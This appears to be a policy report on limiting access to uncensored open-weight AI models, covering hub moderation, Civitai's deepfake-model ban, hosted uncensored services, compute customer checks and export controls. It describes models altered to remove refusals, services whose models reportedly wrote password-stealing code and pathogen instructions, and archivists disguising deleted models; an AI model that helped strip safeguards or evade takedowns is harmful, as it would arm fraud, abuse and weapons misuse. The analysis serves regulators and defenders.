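The first four measures keep a model available to researchers. Civitai tried some of the milder ones before its ban. It stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*.

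### What Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama allow

Hugging Face's content policy forbids, among other things, sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, malicious code and fraudulent material such as phishing. According to ConductAtlas, the company can delete content that breaks the rules or suspend the account behind it. It can also remove content from its rankings (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face may unrank Content*).

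None of these prohibitions mentions uncensored language models, and Hugging Face openly lists thousands of them. The ban on fraudulent material probably covers a model whose page promotes it for scams, but probably not a general-purpose model that complies with a scammer's request, because being able to write a phishing e-mail doesn't make the model itself fraudulent material.

Hugging Face could also remove uncensored language models under two other parts of its policy, without rewriting it. One requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that their content could be used to generate child abuse material or "pro-terror material". Removing a model's refusals on bomb-making arguably increases that risk, but ConductAtlas groups this clause with other sites' rules for Australian users, so it may apply only in Australia. The other part lets Hugging Face act on content outside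 the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks (ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*).

Enforcement depends heavily on users' reports. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that when someone reports a repository, the site opens a public discussion about it. This lets other people check the complaint, but it also alerts anyone who wants the model, and they can save a copy in case the site removes it.

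GitHub mostly hosts the software that runs models, not the weights. Its rules allow hacking tools that also serve security research, but forbid using the site to support an actual attack. The malware generator in the 10a Labs survey was publicly available there, with 25 stars, and a companion hacking tool had 201.

Ollama offers Dolphin models in its registry by default. 10a Labs considers this the main reason so many applications use them. Removing Dolphin from the registry might therefore affect more new applications than deleting hundreds of little-used models from Hugging Face, although people who had already installed Dolphin would keep it.

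### The first moderation cases

Hugging Face had no content policy for such cases in 2022, when it faced one of the first. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained the language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for hate speech. He uploaded the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face and used it to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan.

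Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. Researchers could still have downloaded it, but people without technical skills would have found it harder to use. The staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Such a model could help researchers detect hate speech or help someone harass people.

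Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than ordinary posts, which a moderator can read and judge. A model can produce any number of texts, and its effect depends on what other people do with it.

Judging each model separately also led to inconsistent decisions. In 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing, but kept equivalent models of President Biden (404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*). A co-founder said the site removed one of the models partly because it bans impersonation without consent, a rule that would seem to apply to the Biden models too. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, so the removals raised suspicions of political pressure, but nobody has shown a connection.

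### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's 2025 ban is the closest thing to a natural experiment on removing a whole category of models from a major hub. The models were mostly LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image generator to a particular person or style. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, mainly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

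In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site.

Users had started saving models earlier that month, when Civitai indicated that its rules would change. When Civitai announced the ban, it also gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models. Hundreds of people joined a channel on the chat service Discord to find and save models, and some shared a program that copied them to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 there that July, about a tenth of the number that Civitai had deleted.

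The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists built a separate website where users could look up a deleted model by its old name, old address or hash and follow a link to the copy.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. When Transformer sent it a list of model addresses for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some of the models and left others. One that it left was a video model of an actress, and the model's description referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Its spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report it.

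### Did downloads fall?

No published figures compare total downloads before and after the ban. Studies suggest that determined users still had access to many of the models afterward, while others had more trouble finding them.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs for image models, posted up to May 2026, whose makers advertised them for uses that major hubs prohibit or restrict. They found 8,318 on CivArchive, which indexes models on other sites and publishes no content policy. Civitai had already removed 997 of these (12%), but people could still get them through CivArchive. The 997 include all kinds of prohibited models, so the count doesn't measure how many models of real people remained available.

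Many of CivArchive's links lead to files on Hugging Face. The team traced 3,820 such files to 942 repositories and only 424 accounts, which suggests that Hugging Face could disrupt much of the archive by reviewing a few hundred accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description or a blank one, which makes them harder for users or moderators to notice.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a higher share of deleted models on a 4chan board where users request sexual images of real people. In early 2026, almost all the sexual models shared there came through one archive. Of those, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. This figure doesn't measure how many deleted models survive, because the team collected only links that still worked and would have missed any models that had vanished for good.

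*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the ban caused some inconvenience. On another 4chan board, mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025. One user, who could not find models of two women, complained that people now had to make new celebrity models privately. The data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't show how often people had such trouble before it.

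Even a large fall in downloads would not necessarily mean less abuse, because newer tools can produce a sexual image or video from a single photograph, without a model trained on that person. Banning celebrity models also does little to protect people who are not celebrities, who made up 56% of the targets on the board that Cui and colleagues studied.

### How far image models resemble language models

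Volunteers copy both kinds of model, often use the same hubs, and can disguise a file by giving it an unremarkable name. The Civitai case is therefore useful evidence of how users of uncensored language models might react to a ban. It is weaker evidence of how much access they would lose, for three reasons.

A model that generates images of a particular actress has no ready substitute, although someone can train another from as few as 20 pictures. Uncensored language models are much easier to replace, so deleting individual ones would probably reduce access less.

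Uncensored language models take more storage to archive, however. About 95% of the models that Wang and colleagues found were LoRAs, which are usually far smaller than a complete language model. Volunteers would struggle to save every uncensored language model, but they would only need to save a few good ones.

Uncensored language models are also less likely to draw complaints than models that depict real people. A woman who finds a model of herself can report it, and her name or face shows what the model is for. An uncensored language model usually depicts nobody, and its weights don't reveal which users will commit fraud, so a hub that waited for victims to complain would rarely hear about it.

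### Triangle104 and the arithmetic of copies

The disappearance of Triangle104, a large repackager, gives more direct evidence about language models. The account had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, 11% of all those that 10a Labs counted. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why, so this may not have been a moderation decision.

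Without those 936 copies, the average number of copies per original falls from about 2.4 to 2.1. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist, but does not say how many models lost their only compressed version. Knowing that would show how much the removal affected people with ordinary computers. Another repackager could still compress those models again if the originals were online.

Copies make it much harder to remove a model completely. Suppose that each repository has a 52% chance of removal, independently of the others. If a model has one original and two copies, the chance that the hub removes all three is 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52, or 14%. To raise that chance to 50%, the hub would have to remove 79% of repositories.

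Popular models are harder still to remove completely. Even if the uncensored Mistral-Small-24B and each of its 73 repackaged versions had a 99% chance of removal, the chance that all 74 would be removed is only 48%.

The number of pages removed is also a poor measure of how much downloads fall. If a hub deletes half of a model's pages, people may download it from the others. Removing the few copies that appear first in search results could reduce downloads more than removing many that nobody visits.

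### Separate takedowns and a hub-wide rule

A takedown request usually concerns particular files or pages, as Meta's notice to the Heretic project did. A hub-wide rule covers every model of a certain kind, including copies and later uploads. For example, a hub could prohibit altered models that answer requests about biological weapons if the original model refused them and exceeded a set level of ability in biology.

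Such a rule makes it more likely that a model is fully removed, because the hub decides once for the whole group. If the hub has a 52% chance of identifying an original and then removes every copy of it, the model disappears from the hub in 52% of cases instead of 14%. The hub has to link copies to their originals first, either by scanning the weights or by using the lineage listed on their pages.

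A hub also has to keep removed models from returning. Suppose it takes seven days to find a model, and someone uploads the model again three days after each deletion. The model would be online 70% of the time. If the hub found it in one day, that would fall to 25%. Faster detection would therefore help a great deal even if people never stopped uploading the model.

Hosting sites can already identify unchanged copies of a model file by their hash. 404 Media located the Civitai models using Wagner and Cetinic's list, which included each file's hash. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find exact copies and refuse new ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of the models they remove and alert one another to removals. Hashes would not detect newly compressed copies of language models.

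Civitai's experience also suggests that a hub should not give users much time to save models before it deletes them. It could suspend downloads on the day it announces a rule, then hear appeals before deleting anything. This would protect uploaders from mistaken deletions without giving archivists weeks to copy the models. Copies already on private computers would remain, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out about Civitai's ban.

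Cui and colleagues argue that hubs should focus on stopping harmful models before publication. *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that sites require evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. The equivalent for language models could be a refusal test at upload, at least for those capable enough to do serious damage. The check would delay every uploader slightly, but the hub would not have to track down copies afterwards.

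If the overlap that Lin and colleagues found between hubs still holds, even a perfect rule on one hub would leave a third of uncensored models available elsewhere before anyone moved any files.

### Models that run on the hub's own machines

A hub has much more control over models it runs for its users. Hugging Face hosts demos called Spaces, which let people try a model in a browser without downloading it. AI Forensics audited popular Spaces in June 2026, selecting up to 100 in each of 14 categories. It used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had a filter for their output, and none checked users' prompts or pictures. The audit covered filters written by the demos' makers, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

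The investigators then prompted nine of the models behind popular image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person, and seven did so. They also ran their own Spaces for a week, recording 1,081 requests and returning an error message instead of an image. About 60% of the requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and roughly 50 concerned a minor.

If Hugging Face shuts down a Space, people can no longer use that demo, though they can still look for another or download the model if they have suitable hardware. The audit therefore identifies a place where a hub could act quickly, even though it doesn't measure downloads. Hugging Face could also refuse to run chat demos of uncensored language models while leaving the files online. Delangue proposed a similar compromise for GPT-4chan.

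The European Parliament has approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual sexual images or lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. AI Forensics reported in July that the ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU. The ban does not cover language models that write only text, and it is too early to know whether it has changed what Spaces offer.

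### Displacement and lost visibility

The strongest statistical evidence on displacement comes from websites that share sexual deepfakes, not from model hubs. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest, closed in May 2025 after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other sites. It used trends in other pornography on those sites to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect.

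Activity rose above the estimate on all three. One site had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and 4chan's request board had about 3,294 more posts. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law moved activity elsewhere instead of suppressing it.

The size of the increase suggests displacement was only part of the cause. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts over seven years, or roughly 134 a week, far fewer than the increase on either site. Better AI tools may explain much of the growth, because they would increase deepfakes without affecting most of the pornography used for comparison. The first site's increase also began before the closure. The study is good evidence that the two events did not stop the activity, but it doesn't show how many people moved.

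Evidence that restrictions push models from one hosting site to another has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report that a large group of models appeared on CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They interpret this as developers moving from Civitai. But CivArchive indexes models from other sites, so a single bulk import could have produced the same pattern.

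Removing models from a hub can reduce total downloads even if some downloads move elsewhere. If a hub's rule ended 100,000 downloads a month and 30,000 of them moved to other sites, the net reduction would be 70,000. To measure the net reduction, a regulator should choose a group of models before the rule takes effect, then track downloads of those models, their copies and close substitutes on several hubs for at least six months.

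Removals can also make the remaining models harder to monitor. Models that people now label "uncensored" could reappear under meaningless names, as the Civitai models did. Medeiros and colleagues found that some experienced 4chan users moved more extreme material to Session, an encrypted messaging app, citing American law as a reason. Researchers would struggle to find a model there. A regulator could detect such moves by asking monitors to join a sample of the forums and check whether models missing from public hubs still circulate.

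As with hidden labels, this loss matters most for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But leaving such a model on a public hub just to observe it would be hard to justify, because anyone could download it in the meantime. A hub can instead save the download records and a copy of the model for investigators before it removes the page.

### Mistakes and legitimate research

A broad rule will also remove models that people use lawfully. Two of the models Civitai deleted depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media notes that someone might use such a model for satire. Security firms would lose models they use. If a hub deletes a model that researchers have studied, other researchers may be unable to check the results.

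Human review before deletion and a working appeals process would reduce these errors. Users who disagree with Hugging Face's decisions can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute-settlement body, according to ConductAtlas. A hub should publish the share of removals it reverses. A high share would suggest that its rule is too broad or its reviewers too hasty, though a low share might only mean that few people appeal.

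A hub could hide the page of a model that has both research value and serious risks, and give access only to people who identify themselves and explain their purpose. One dishonest or careless recipient could still republish the weights. A unique watermark in each recipient's copy could help the hub trace such a leak, if the model was not already circulating.

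## Controls on paid access and on computing power

Few people can afford a machine that can run a very large uncensored model, so most rent hardware by the hour or pay a service to run the model for them. Hardware rental companies and these services can check their customers and turn some away, which gives regulators a way to act after the weights are public. This works only for models too big for a home computer, and current law makes little use of it.

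### How much hardware a model needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. Repackagers often compress models to 4 bits per parameter, or half a byte. At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB and runs on a laptop. The table gives the same estimate for larger models. These estimates cover only the weights, and a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

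| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | Laptop |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24 billion | 12 GB | Gaming graphics card |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre card |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB cards |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB cards |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) confirms the model's size and its 4-bit format. Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, measured the published files at 1,561 GB. That is somewhat larger than the estimate and would take 20 cards. The difference probably comes from scaling factors that the format stores alongside the weights, and from parts of the model kept at higher precision. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight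 NVIDIA B300 cards, which have much more memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 cards, but that advice is for companies serving many customers efficiently.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. A patient user could keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower than a graphics card's. The parameters for one token take up about 52 GB, so a machine that reads 300 GB a second could produce at most six tokens a second. It would still need over 1.5 TB of memory, far more than a home computer has.

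Renting the hardware is much easier. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour, so a ten-hour session would cost $640, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for an organised criminal group. Running the same hardware around the clock would cost about $46,000 a month, and a service charging $20 a month would need some 2,300 subscribers to cover it. Regulators can find a business that size because it has to advertise and take payments, but a group that rents the hardware for one evening is much harder to notice.

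Hadley calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". He worries that someone will run an uncensored version of a leading model in a permissive country and sell access to anyone with an account. Running a very large model is a greater obstacle than removing its refusals, which researchers have already done in experiments on Kimi K2.

Most people who use uncensored models don't need to rent computing power. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the repositories in the survey by 10a Labs, and even the uncensored Mistral-Small-24B runs on a good gaming computer. Controls on hosts would therefore do little to prevent fraud or harassment, for which small models are often good enough. They make more sense as a defense against serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the extra ability of the largest models matters most.

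### What Venice.ai and Abliteration.ai sell

Venice.ai offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio. Its own uncensored text model costs $0.20 per million input tokens. The company reported a refusal rate of 2.2% for the version it commissioned from the creator of Dolphin. It also sells access to a model that someone altered with Heretic.

Venice presents itself as a defence against concentrated power and surveillance. Venice's chief operating officer argued in a conference talk, summarised in Devcon's *The Future of AI* (2024), that a few companies could otherwise decide what counts as true and who may use AI. Its co-founder told SiliconANGLE (2026) that people ask chatbots about their health, legal problems and relationships, and that a breach, a disgruntled employee or a government subpoena could expose those conversations. The company concedes that its lighter safeguards raise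 questions about misuse, and says it has some protections against illegal activity.

Abliteration.ai is aimed at software developers. Its page *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* promises fewer refusals "in valid workflows" such as security testing and producing training data. Developers can switch to it from OpenAI by changing an address and a key in their software. The customer, not the company, is responsible for legal and safety controls. An optional add-on can block requests and keep an audit log. *Uncensored LLM API Platform*, which names the operator as Social Keyboard, Inc., reports that the company's model refused three of 100 harmful prompts.

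*AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that Abliteration.ai's models include an altered version of GLM-5.3. Z.AI's staged release of that model may have given defenders time to prepare, but it didn't keep an uncensored version off the market. Mills also reports that the service's models wrote code for stealing saved passwords and gave instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, but does not say who tested the models or whether anyone checked the instructions. Mills dates the launch to September 2026, although the company was already advertising the service in May.

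Both services have stayed open despite any pressure from regulators or payment companies. Venice was planning an expansion in July, and LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many AI services, listed current prices for Abliteration.ai in late October. European law requires little of such companies. The uncensored Mistral model that Venice commissioned is probably too small to pose systemic risk, so any provider duties would be mostly paperwork. The duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine doesn't restrict what the machine may answer.

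### Checking who rents the hardware

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would also cover foreign resellers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", and "IaaS" for renting out servers and storage.) Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers whose projects could produce a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

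The proposal is not law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, listed it as not enacted in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still treated it as pending in 2026 in *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* and expected companies to get a year to comply once it was final. The proposal therefore can't have changed the supply of uncensored models.

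Even a final rule would have large gaps. American customers would be exempt, and the reporting duty covers training a large model, so it would miss both removing a model's refusals, which takes very little computation, and running the modified model, which takes no training. The identity check would be more useful, because if police traced an attack to a rented server, the cloud company could tell them who had paid for it, unless the customer had used a stolen identity or a front company.

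An American chip export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes some data centres check their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a licence is required when a data centre anywhere in the world uses covered chips to give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead.

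The rule is designed to restrict these countries' access to computing power, and whether it applies does not depend on what the customer runs. Its threshold is also far too high to apply to someone running one uncensored model. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and NVIDIA's H100, a common 80 GB card, scores about 15,800. Reaching the threshold would take around 760 of these cards, while 20 can hold Kimi K3.

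The rule does set a precedent for requiring data centres to find out who their customers are, but the precedent may not last, because a court might conclude that Congress has to act first. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to give it the power to control it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the rule's full effect won't be visible before mid-February 2027.

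### Terms of use, licences and payments

Cloud companies can already refuse customers under their own terms. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, prohibits using its AI service to develop malware, produce phishing content at scale or bypass models' built-in safety measures. Breaking these rules can lead to immediate suspension.

How well a company can enforce such terms depends on what it sells. A company that runs the model itself knows which model it is running and can screen prompts. One that rents out whole servers usually sees only that a customer is using a lot of computing power. It could inspect the customer's files, but hospitals and banks rent servers on the understanding that no one will inspect theirs. Asking customers which model they run would be less intrusive, and a false answer would give the company grounds to close the account.

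The developer of an open-weight model can also put pressure on hosts through its licence. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined annual revenue. This also applies to altered versions, so Moonshot could refuse to let a large host sell an uncensored Kimi K3. But Moonshot evidently wrote the clause to protect its revenue. The licence doesn't require hosts to keep the safeguards, and smaller hosts need no agreement.

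Payment companies may have more influence. Civitai's ban on models of real people is the best evidence that financial pressure can change what an AI service offers, although Civitai cited payment processors as only one of its reasons. A hosted service may be more vulnerable to this pressure than a download site, because it has to pay for hardware every month and can't rely on volunteers to keep copies available.

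Venice is less exposed to this kind of pressure. It has a crypto token called DIEM, and each DIEM entitles its holder to $1 of access a day, according to The Grid. At Venice's price for its uncensored model, $1 pays for 5 million input tokens. People trade DIEM on decentralised exchanges, which card companies don't control. Most casual customers would still find a card easier, so losing card payments could reduce a service's audience without closing it.

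Payment companies also make these decisions privately, and the businesses they drop may have no effective way to appeal. If a government wants to stop a service, a court order against a named company is more accountable than an informal request to the company's bank.

### Liability and logs

A law could make hosted services liable when they knowingly help someone do serious harm. General criminal law already covers the clearest cases, such as a seller who helps a customer plan a fraud. It is much harder to hold a company responsible when it knows only that some of its many customers are probably criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group use their services and failing to do enough to remove it. A court might be less forgiving towards a company that advertises that its models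 don't refuse requests, but Abliteration.ai can point to the lawful uses it promotes.

A rule that depends on what a company knows also gives companies a reason not to check how customers use their services. Abliteration.ai's developer said on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new software, that by default the service stores only times, token counts and error codes, not prompts or answers. Investigators could learn from those records that an account sent 40,000 tokens one night, but not whether the customer was writing malware.

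Venice runs open-weight models on other companies' processors and removes the user's internet address before passing on the prompt, according to *Venice AI vs ChatGPT*, by the crypto payments company Plisio. The company whose hardware runs the model may therefore not know whose request it is processing, and a customer who has paid in crypto may leave the police very little evidence.

Lawmakers could close part of this gap by imposing duties on services that receive a specific warning. If police reported that a user was planning an attack, for example, the service would have to preserve the account's records and suspend it. Lawmakers could also require services to screen prompts for a few very dangerous subjects. The EU AI Act's logging duty applies to systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. General chatbots don't normally fall into that class.

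Requiring services to store every conversation would create the collection of medical and legal secrets that Venice's co-founder warns about. Screening conversations and storing only the flagged ones would be less intrusive, but would still do considerable harm to privacy. If one conversation in a million is dangerous and a filter wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, the service would store about 1,000 innocent conversations for every dangerous one. It could delete them after a short review, but someone would have to read them first.

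Screening could also push people who value their privacy to run models on their own computers, where nobody can see misuse. This is less likely with models the size of Kimi K3, because few people could run them at home. A sensible rule would therefore cover only services that run altered versions of large models found dangerous in a worst-case test. Hadley similarly wants hosts to make proportionate checks on customers who run uncensored models at scale.

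### How the control could weaken

The largest open-weight models are still growing. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as Kimi K2, so the best uncensored model at any time may continue to need rented hardware. But a particular dangerous ability takes less computing power to run over time. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computation as Kimi K2's. If other developers use similar methods in smaller models, some of those could match models that only a data centre can run today. The Irish Times reports that open-weight models have historically narrowed the gap with leading closed ones within six to 12 months. The delay before a laptop-sized model catches up is at least as important for this kind of control.

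A regulator could measure that delay directly. Every three months, it could run a fixed set of unpublished tests on the best uncensored models of several sizes and record the cheapest hardware that can run a model with a dangerous score. Once an ordinary gaming computer is enough, checks on hosts can no longer contain the dangerous ability, even if every host complies.

Hosts can also become harder to influence. Venice told SiliconANGLE that it plans to buy its own processors instead of renting them. No cloud company could then cut it off, though a government could still act against Venice itself. Smaller operators may be harder to find. 10a Labs identified 110 applications for the messaging app Telegram, where users can chat with an uncensored model without installing anything. A rule that closed a large service would scatter the supply if dozens of these applications then appeared.

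Test purchases would show whether customer checks work. Inspectors could try to rent enough hardware for Kimi K3 from a sample of hosts, using incomplete or false identity documents, and count how many hosts accept. The sample should include foreign hosts and resellers, since a domestic rule may only send customers abroad.

Prices can also help show whether a rule has made uncensored access scarcer. If it has, services should be able to charge more for an altered model than others charge for the original. If both cost about the same and many services sell the uncensored version, the rule probably isn't restricting supply.

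## Models released from other countries

The United States can regulate a company that hosts Kimi K3 in an American data centre, but it cannot stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights in China. This limit matters more now that modifiers rely heavily on Chinese models. In the 10a Labs survey, the share of new uncensored models built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and it has stayed near half since then. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8.

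The US government can try to delay Chinese releases by limiting developers' access to chips and American models. It can also restrict who uses Chinese models in the United States. Early reports suggest that the limits on developers may delay some releases, but that the restrictions on users would do little to reduce misuse.

### Why export law stops at publication

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, but it exempts anything already public. *§ 734.7 Published*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exempts software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Open libraries are one of the bureau's examples. Weights that anyone can download from a hub seem to qualify.

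The exemption doesn't apply to some encryption software or to files that let a machine make a gun. The Commerce Department could try to exclude powerful models too. That would bind American developers and perhaps American hubs, but a Chinese company could still upload its weights to a Chinese hub.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, a government has to deal with only one company.

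In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered only certain advanced closed models and, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American controls by publishing a stronger open-weight model. The exemption made some sense, since guarding a closed model achieves little when people can download a better one. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

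Governments have much more control over hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept users from finding and exploiting software flaws with the models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

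The directive's legal basis was weak. The department had advised for years that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown calls the department's new position novel. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

According to Lawfare, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence the day after the directive and promoted it as a model any company could run on its own hardware. The directive gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off, but it did not cause the release, because Z.AI must have trained the model well before 12 June.

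### Chips and rented computing power

If a Chinese developer has too few chips, it has to train for longer, train a smaller model or wait for more hardware. Its models, and the uncensored versions that others make from them, then come out later or are less capable, but models that are already public stay available.

The United States has required licences for exports of NVIDIA's H100 to China since 2022. Chinese companies have found several ways around the restrictions. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered the country within a few months. Huawei makes its own chips, but in smaller numbers. Developers also rent American chips in data centres outside China, a practice the November 2026 rule restricts.

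The licence threshold, about 750 H100s, applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres that share work, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting one training run between two sites. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns if it later rents them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review. Jones Day adds that a licence is required when someone else uses the computing power to train a model for a Chinese company.

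This threshold is low enough to affect the training of a leading model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the training took about 1.9×10²⁵ operations. At a realistic 4×10¹⁴ operations per second per card, 750 H100s would need about two years to complete it.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so at the usual pace K4 would be due in January 2027, about half a year earlier.

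This forecast assumes the worst case, and Moonshot may keep some access. Officials will review each existing data centre's licence application separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule applies worldwide, so a European data centre would also need a licence unless it stayed below the threshold.

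Moonshot may also have lost some capacity already. It reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but the report does not establish that the rule was the reason.

The effect will differ between developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If DeepSeek published a model as good as Kimi K4 in January, a six-month delay at Moonshot would barely affect how capable the best available uncensored model is.

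A flagship model's delay is an incomplete measure of how much a developer has been slowed, as Z.AI's releases also show. Z.AI missed its November 2026 target for GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. But that same month it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.4's weights take up about 375 GB, compared with 1,500 GB for GLM-5.5. If a shortage of chips leads developers to make smaller models this capable and publish their weights, more people will be able to run uncensored versions, and checks on hosting companies will catch fewer of those people.

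Chip controls may also encourage companies to publish weights. Mint suggests that Chinese developers release their models' weights partly because they lack the hardware to serve all their customers, and companies elsewhere can host the models instead. If so, the controls could delay Chinese models but lead developers to release more of them openly. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Export controls may also become less effective over time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects American models to extend their lead in the near term, but he thinks Chinese developers could eventually become less vulnerable to the controls as they switch to domestic chips. Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when developers all over the world share and adapt open-weight models.

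### Action against distillation

Developers can also save time by distilling stronger models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation accounts for Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

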